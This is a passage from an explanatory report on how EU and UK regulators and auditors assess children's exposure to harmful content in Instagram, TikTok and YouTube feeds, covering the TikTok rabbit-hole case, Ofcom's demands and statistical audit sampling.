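Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and its findings disturbing. She said they supported the idea that Instagram was profiling vulnerable teenagers and showing them more harmful content. Her assessment of the study is easier to accept than the idea of profiling, because Instagram may respond only to what a teenager lingers on, without inferring her state of mind. Meta's researchers could not rule out that unhappy teenagers had looked for these posts. A third factor, such as an existing eating disorder, could also explain both what the teenagers were shown and how they felt.

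Meta could run an experiment that shows fewer body-focused posts to a randomly chosen half of teenagers, then asks both halves the same question a few months later. If the first half felt better than the second, the posts had been contributing to the problem. This experiment would be easier to justify than one that added such posts, because it would only reduce exposure.

A restriction can be justified without that answer, however. Even if vulnerable teenagers are seeking out this material, a feed that gives them more of it is concerning, and Meta's own advisers had supported limiting such material.

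The researchers called it "not necessarily surprising" that Meta's existing tools had missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, because the company had only recently begun building an algorithm to detect such posts. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram since July 2025.

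How much that achieved depends on what Meta counted. If it counted only posts that the old tools could recognise, halving them would have cut total sensitive content by less than 1%. If the new algorithm found most of the posts those tools missed, the improvement could be large. Repeating the manual review with a new sample of teenagers would show which is closer to the truth.

Outsiders know about the study only because Reuters obtained a document that Meta had marked as not for distribution. A company that can link what users see in their feeds to how they feel can run the most informative studies, but it can also withhold those with unwelcome results.

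### Which measure should count as success

Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) for the October report has separate questions about how much harmful content services carry, how often children encounter it, and what physical or psychological harm it does. A restriction could improve one of these without changing the others.

The share of children who see any harmful content is the easiest measure to survey, but it changes little as children are shown less of that content. Suppose every child watches 90 videos a day for 28 days, or 2,520 in all, and restricted videos appear at random.

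| Restricted share of videos | Average number seen in four weeks | Children who see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.05% | 1.3 | 72% |
| 0.01% | 0.25 | 22% |

A service that removed nine in ten restricted videos would move children from the first row to the second, and a survey like Ofcom's would record a fall of only eight points. These figures show that feeds could become much safer while the survey's headline figure hardly changed, but they don't estimate what UK children see, because real exposure is less even. Ofcom does not yet distinguish children who saw one harmful video from those who see them constantly, though it is considering doing so in future surveys.

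A rate per hour would show the improvement, but it can mislead. If a girl sees two fasting clips in one hour of viewing one week and three in two hours the next, her rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per hour even though she has seen more clips. A company could lower the rate just by keeping children watching longer. The rate should therefore appear alongside the number of such clips each child sees per week.

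Severity matters because one video of suicide instructions may do more damage than fifty insults. As a rough measure of severity, Ofcom's survey asked children, before they saw the list, whether they had seen anything inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable. The share who said yes fell significantly, from 29% to 24%. Ofcom suggests that the worst material may have become less common, but warns that children may not accurately remember how they felt. Upset is also a poor guide for some of the children most at risk, because a girl who is already starving herself may find a fasting clip encouraging.

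For a ban such as the UK's on primary priority content, the most useful measure would be the number of restricted videos that feeds recommend to each child per week, reported by category, both as an average and for the most exposed tenth of children. Platforms could calculate this from their logs and have people label random samples to correct for what the classifiers miss. Surveys would still have to cover comments, games and group chats, as well as children whom the platform has mistaken for adults.

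## How regulators and auditors inspect a platform's own systems

Platforms hold the logs of what they recommended to each child, and most of the records that could explain why a child was shown a restricted video. Regulators in the EU and the UK can demand these records, and EU law also requires large platforms to hire outside auditors.

If five of the 50 videos in a 14-year-old's feed are sad, an investigator with the logs can look up how, at the time, the service had labelled each video, how it had classified her account, and what limit on repetition was in force.

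### What the company's records can settle

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and weights | Whether viewing time raises a video's score, and by how much | How often restricted videos appear |
| Thresholds and limits | How suspicious a video must look before the feed drops it | Whether the classifier's estimates are accurate |
| Experiment results | What changed when engineers switched a safeguard on | Effects that nobody measured |
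| Logs | What the feed recommended to each account, and in what order | Whether the account's age is right |
| Internal risk assessments | Which dangers staff knew about, and how serious they thought them | Whether they were correct |

Experiment results are especially valuable because they can separate a safeguard's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Companies often test a change by withholding it from a randomly chosen control group. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review of one such group, first reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, including Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. US senators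 demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

Comparing that 10% with everyone else could show how well the changes worked, which no test account can do. It cannot show whether the changes would have saved one particular boy. The experiment also meant leaving some children without a protection that the company had already built, so a regulator who asks for experimental evidence should also ask how the company obtained it.

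### Risk reports, audits and data access in the EU

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks their services create, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover harm to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, and consider how the recommender system contributes. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and lists testing and adapting the recommender system as one of them.

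Article 37 adds an annual audit by an outside firm, which the platform chooses and pays. To limit the conflict of interest, the DSA bars firms that have, in the previous 12 months, sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. It also bars fees that depend on the result and audits by the same firm for more than ten years in a row.

Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. For each duty, they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform must publish it along with its risk assessment, list of measures and response to the recommendations. It can remove confidential information from the public versions.

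That standard governs how sure the auditor must be, but it does not define a safe feed. Suppose a platform says it limits runs of dieting videos. An auditor can confirm with great confidence that the software exists, that it runs every day and that staff review it. But unless somebody has said how many dieting videos are too many, the auditor has no figure to compare with what a 14-year-old sees. An honest positive opinion could therefore give her parents very little information about whether her feed is safe.

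Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission and national regulators can demand data from a platform and require it to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. Researchers can also apply for data that isn't public if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve each application. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for it to be changed. The rules for these applications took effect only in October 2025.

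A separate part of Article 40 covers public data. In preliminary findings issued in October 2025, the Commission objected to TikTok's arrangements for giving researchers this data, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*.

### Risk assessments and inspection powers in the UK

In the UK, a service that children are likely to use must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" children's risk assessment, keep it up to date, and repeat the relevant parts before making a significant change. The UK does not require an annual outside audit, and companies generally do not have to publish the full assessment.

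Ofcom's Code also recommends, in Measure PCU A4, that large services with several kinds of risk have an internal function that independently assesses whether their safety measures keep working and reports to the board or an audit committee. The company's existing internal auditors can do this job, so the function needs to be independent only of the team that built the feed. Internal auditors know where the records are and can inspect them all year, but their employer decides what happens to unfavourable findings.

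Ofcom can send companies legally binding information requests and fine those that don't answer. It can also require a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom either Ofcom or the company appoints. The company pays in both cases. Ofcom can also demand remote access to watch a service's systems, including its algorithms, as they run.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment | The platform | The service |
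| Who checks it routinely | An outside firm, every year | The company's own assurance function, at large and riskier services |
| Who chooses an outside expert | The platform | Ofcom, or the company on Ofcom's orders |
| Who pays | The platform | The service |
| What the public sees | Risk and audit reports, with confidential parts removed | Usually what Ofcom or the company decides to release |

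Who chooses the expert probably matters more than who pays. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to avoid offending the company that awards it. An expert chosen by Ofcom doesn't have that reason, even though the company still pays. However, the EU audit happens every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while a skilled person's report happens only if Ofcom decides it is worthwhile.

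### The TikTok case: addictive design and minors' accounts

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It closed the part on advertising transparency in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. In 2026 it issued three more sets of preliminary findings. None of them is a final decision, and TikTok can contest the evidence behind each.

The European Commission's February findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. The Commission considered that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok holds that information for every account, so the Commission was criticising how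 the company used its own records.

The Commission also doubted TikTok's remedies, saying that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. It based these views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to information requests, as well as published research and interviews with experts. TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*.

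On 24 July the European Commission preliminarily found that minors could make their TikTok accounts public, which let anyone see their videos, even people without an account (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also found that the feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. Strangers could find minors' private accounts through other users' follower lists and see their profile photographs, according to Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

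This part of the case concerns children mainly as people who post videos. The Commission wants minors' videos to be visible by default only to users they have accepted, and wants TikTok to stop recommending them in the For You feed altogether. This is a hard constraint that software can check without judging a video's content, but the check would miss a 16-year-old who claimed to be 20. TikTok said it would review the findings and work constructively with the Commission, according to Foo (2026), in *EU*.

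### The TikTok case: rabbit holes

The 6 November findings matter most for feeds because they concern what the algorithm learns. European officials told Martin that no EU regulator had previously directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

According to the press release, IP/26/2361, TikTok's algorithm personalises the feed using engagement such as watching and liking. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the Commission's list of possible effects, which includes sadness, anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

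Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The case is therefore about sequences of videos, and even a perfect filter for banned videos would not resolve it.

The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes. Officials said that TikTok identified some of the issues in its own risk assessments but did not analyse them properly.

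*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's published risk report for 2025. TikTok accepts in the report that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even if each video complies with the rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell how much of either rating comes from rabbit holes, or whether the risk is greater for minors than for adults.

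Isola also found that the evidence for TikTok's main safeguard doesn't match what the safeguard does. The safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, spreads out similar videos that its rules allow. To support the medium rating, however, the report cites removals of videos that broke TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. TikTok could remove all of those videos and still repeatedly show a girl permitted videos about dieting. The report also doesn't say how much repetition dispersion allows, only that TikTok adjusts its "risk tolerance" as new information comes in.

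The Commission's second preliminary finding is that TikTok's safeguards are ineffective. In its view, dispersion does not reduce similar recommendations enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the Commission, "not interested" stops working because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

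Independent evidence only partly supports this. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the button outweighed viewing time at first, but later viewing sometimes undid the button's effect. This fits what officials said about the effect fading, but fits less well with the idea that viewing time always outweighs the button.

According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission at this stage wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

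TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how its platform works, and that users already have direct, intuitive control over what they see. TikTok can now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story, says a fine could come in 2027 and that the Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

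### How strong the Commission's evidence is

Officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible for showing that feeds fill up with one subject, because this can be seen in the feeds themselves.

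If the videos came from test accounts, the strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts there were as well as how many videos. With the correlation of 0.1 that Xue and colleagues' results imply, 20,000 videos from 20 accounts carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, while 20,000 from 400 accounts carry about as much as 3,400. The Commission has not said how it collected the videos. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, which is a fair reason, but it means that only TikTok can check the work for now. Outsiders should suspend judgement on how often the rabbit holes occur until the Commission publishes a decision with its reasoning.

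Checking the proposed remedy would take much more inside access than finding the problem did, because viewing time can affect a feed in at least three places. It can shape the profile that retrieval uses to find candidates, it can be one of the responses that the ranking model predicts, and managers can use it to decide which updates to keep. If TikTok removed viewing time from the first two but still kept only the updates that made people watch longer, the feed could gradually come to rely on other signals in place of viewing time, such as replays or opening the comments.

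An outsider could run part of the check by giving two groups of accounts the same likes and follows but different viewing times, and seeing whether their feeds diverge. An inspector would have to read the company's records of how it approves changes to check the third place.

The Commission also wants a general rule. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials described the TikTok case as a "scene setter" for the proposed law. Because the rule would prohibit only sole reliance on engagement, a platform could ask each child to choose one topic, give that choice a tiny weight, and say that it no longer relied on engagement alone.

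### Ofcom's demands and the companies' answers

Ofcom began by collecting more than a hundred of the companies' own assessments, and said it found "unacceptable issues" with many of them. Many services changed their risk levels after its feedback, and Snapchat's owner, Snap, significantly revised its ratings in several key areas. Ofcom also took enforcement action against two providers that had not responded to its information requests.

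On 12 March 2026 it wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and gave them seven weeks to reply. It demanded protection from grooming, safer feeds, effective minimum ages, and an end to testing new products on children. The demands varied by company, and its priorities for safer feeds were TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

In the replies, which Ofcom reported on 21 May, the companies offered much more on grooming than on feeds. Snap agreed to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended measures against grooming. On feeds, Meta promised to bring Instagram's film-style settings to Facebook, and Ofcom said it was too early to tell whether that would meaningfully reduce harm.

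TikTok and YouTube did not commit to any significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. YouTube described its existing safeguards, including limits on some repeated recommendations, and TikTok described its recommender and protections. Even if these systems operate as described, that wouldn't make the feeds safe, and neither company appears to have published a figure for how often children's feeds contain restricted videos.

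Ofcom relied mainly on its survey, in which children reported seeing harmful content as often as before. The survey can't show why, so Ofcom also sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube binding requests for details of how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. All three had answered by May. Ofcom said it was considering skilled persons' reports and remote viewing to verify the answers independently, and it acknowledged that outside scrutiny "may be the only way" to understand the systems fully. It promised a further update in July, and that month it opened an investigation of TikTok, partly over age checks.

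The public learned little from the platforms' replies to Ofcom. Snap and Meta replied in confidence. YouTube and Roblox gave Ofcom letters it could publish, and TikTok published a blog post but kept its detailed reply confidential. Parents can read that YouTube and TikTok consider their feeds safe, but they can't examine the evidence the companies gave Ofcom.

### Whether Meta assessed Instants before launch

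On 6 October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Instagram Instants, a feature for sharing disappearing photographs that Meta had launched in May. It was Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act (Fox, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*, 2026). According to *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026), a report in The News International, Ofcom is examining whether Meta carried out a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risks to children and the risks from illegal content before the launch.

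Meta says it carried out the assessment and informed Ofcom before the launch (Loupia, 2026, *Instagram : le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants*). It also points to safeguards that block screenshots, resharing and forwarding (Free Press Journal, *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*). The safeguards are relevant to how risky the feature is, but a company could build a reasonably safe feature without doing the required analysis. Neither the safeguards nor the advance notice to Ofcom shows whether Meta assessed the risks properly.

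The Instants case matters for recommendation feeds, even though Instants is not one, because the same duty applies to a major change in a recommender. If Ofcom defines "suitable and sufficient" in its decision, engineers will know better what they must examine before replacing a ranking model. They might need to check, for example, whether the new model still applies the labels that kept fasting clips away from children.

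### Self-assessment, vague standards and slow cases

The risk assessments are easy to criticize because the company that profits from a feed also rates its dangers. Ofcom's experience supports this criticism. If many services raised or otherwise changed their ratings only after a regulator read the assessments, the original assessments were not reliable.

The best arguments for keeping self-assessment are that nobody outside the company knows the system well enough to write the first draft, and that a written assessment can later serve as evidence. TikTok's own reports helped to show that it knew about concentrated content, whereas a company that had written nothing could have claimed ignorance. But these arguments give little reason to trust the ratings, particularly if companies learn to write less down.

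Lawyers tend to object more to the standards. In *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May asks where engagement ends and addiction begins. Edward Taelman, a partner at Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less attractive app. Companies do need to know what they must change before they face a fine of 6% of turnover.

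A regulator could let each company choose its own measure and numerical limit, then hold the company to them. This would avoid a fixed rule, which regulators can argue would suit some services badly and quickly go out of date. TikTok's risk tolerance is undisclosed and adjustable, so it neither gives the company certainty nor protects the public.

The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the February findings but called DSA enforcement slow (*Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026)). The rabbit-hole findings came two years and eight months after the case opened. A child who was 14 when it opened was 16 or 17 by then, and the feed may have changed many times. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, so later cases should move faster. Part of the delay also comes from the accused company's right to see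 the evidence and reply.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, faced the same complaint in Parliament on 20 October. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes because it couldn't measure companies against rules that didn't exist yet. Meta had also sued Ofcom three times, and that week two of Ofcom's lawyers were in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Cheshire accepted that Ofcom needed to share "some metrics" so that people could see whether children's experiences were improving. This was sensible, because counting codes, letters and investigations measures only the regulator's effort.

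### What an auditor would need to test a restriction

Neither EU nor UK law sets a maximum violation rate for feeds, but a company could state one. Suppose it says that no more than 1 in 2,000 recommendations to under-18s, or 0.05%, will be primary priority content. An auditor can test that claim with a random sample from its logs.

The auditor first chooses how many recommendations to check, *n*, and then how many violations, *c*, to allow. If ε is the stated limit and *X* is the number of violations in the sample, *c* is the largest number for which

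$$P(X \le c \mid \text{violation rate} = \varepsilon) \le 0.05$$

A feed at the limit would then pass at most one time in 20. The table also shows how often a feed with half the permitted violations would pass.

| Recommendations checked | Violations allowed | Chance that a feed at half the limit passes | Labelling time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 22% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 8 | 66% | 500 hours |
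| 60,000 | 20 | 92% | 1,000 hours |

With the small sample, most feeds that were well within the limit would fail, so a company could fairly reject the result. Labeling the largest sample would take one person more than half a year, which is a modest amount of work for a platform with millions of young users.

These figures assume that the recommendations are independent. Auditors with logs can come close to independence by sampling one recommendation from each of 60,000 children, which no team running test accounts could do. This method gives every child equal weight, while sampling from the full list of recommendations would give more weight to the heaviest users. The auditor should therefore decide in advance whether the limit applies to the average across children or across recommendations.

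Labelling errors could easily ruin such a test. If reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless video in 1,000, they would add about 60 false violations to the largest sample, three times the number allowed. A second panel would therefore have to check every flagged video. To estimate how many real violations the reviewers missed, the auditor could mix in clips that specialists had already classified. If reviewers caught only 80% of the violations among those clips, the auditor would divide the measured rate by 0.8.

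The logs also need to record how the service classified each account at the time, and on what evidence. The auditor could then test 13- to 15-year-olds, 16- and 17-year-olds, and accounts of unestablished age separately, since a good average can hide a bad result for the youngest. Children whom the service had mistaken for adults would still be missing from the first two groups. The auditor could find some of them by checking what accounts later reclassified as children's were recommended before the correction. This would miss children whom the service never identified, but it would be much better than counting all the misclassified children as adults.

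Auditing a limit on repetition takes less sampling. If a service says it allows at most two body-comparison videos in any 50 consecutive videos, software can check every run of 50 in every child's log, and people need to check only a sample of the labels that classify the videos.

Measures that only lower a video's position are the hardest to test, because the auditor has to know what the feed would have shown without them. Auditors could find out by using a control group, but that would expose some children to the videos. A safer method is to have the software calculate, for a sample of requests, the list it would have produced without the measure, and store that list without showing it to anyone. If the stored lists contain 40 violent videos in every 1,000 places and the lists shown to children contain 8, the measure removes 80% of them at that step. This comparison does not account for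 how a child's interests might have changed after watching the 32 removed videos.

Finally, the auditor should choose the test dates and draw the sample without warning the company. Otherwise engineers could tighten the filter for the week of the test and loosen it afterwards, and a 14-year-old could see fasting clips again.
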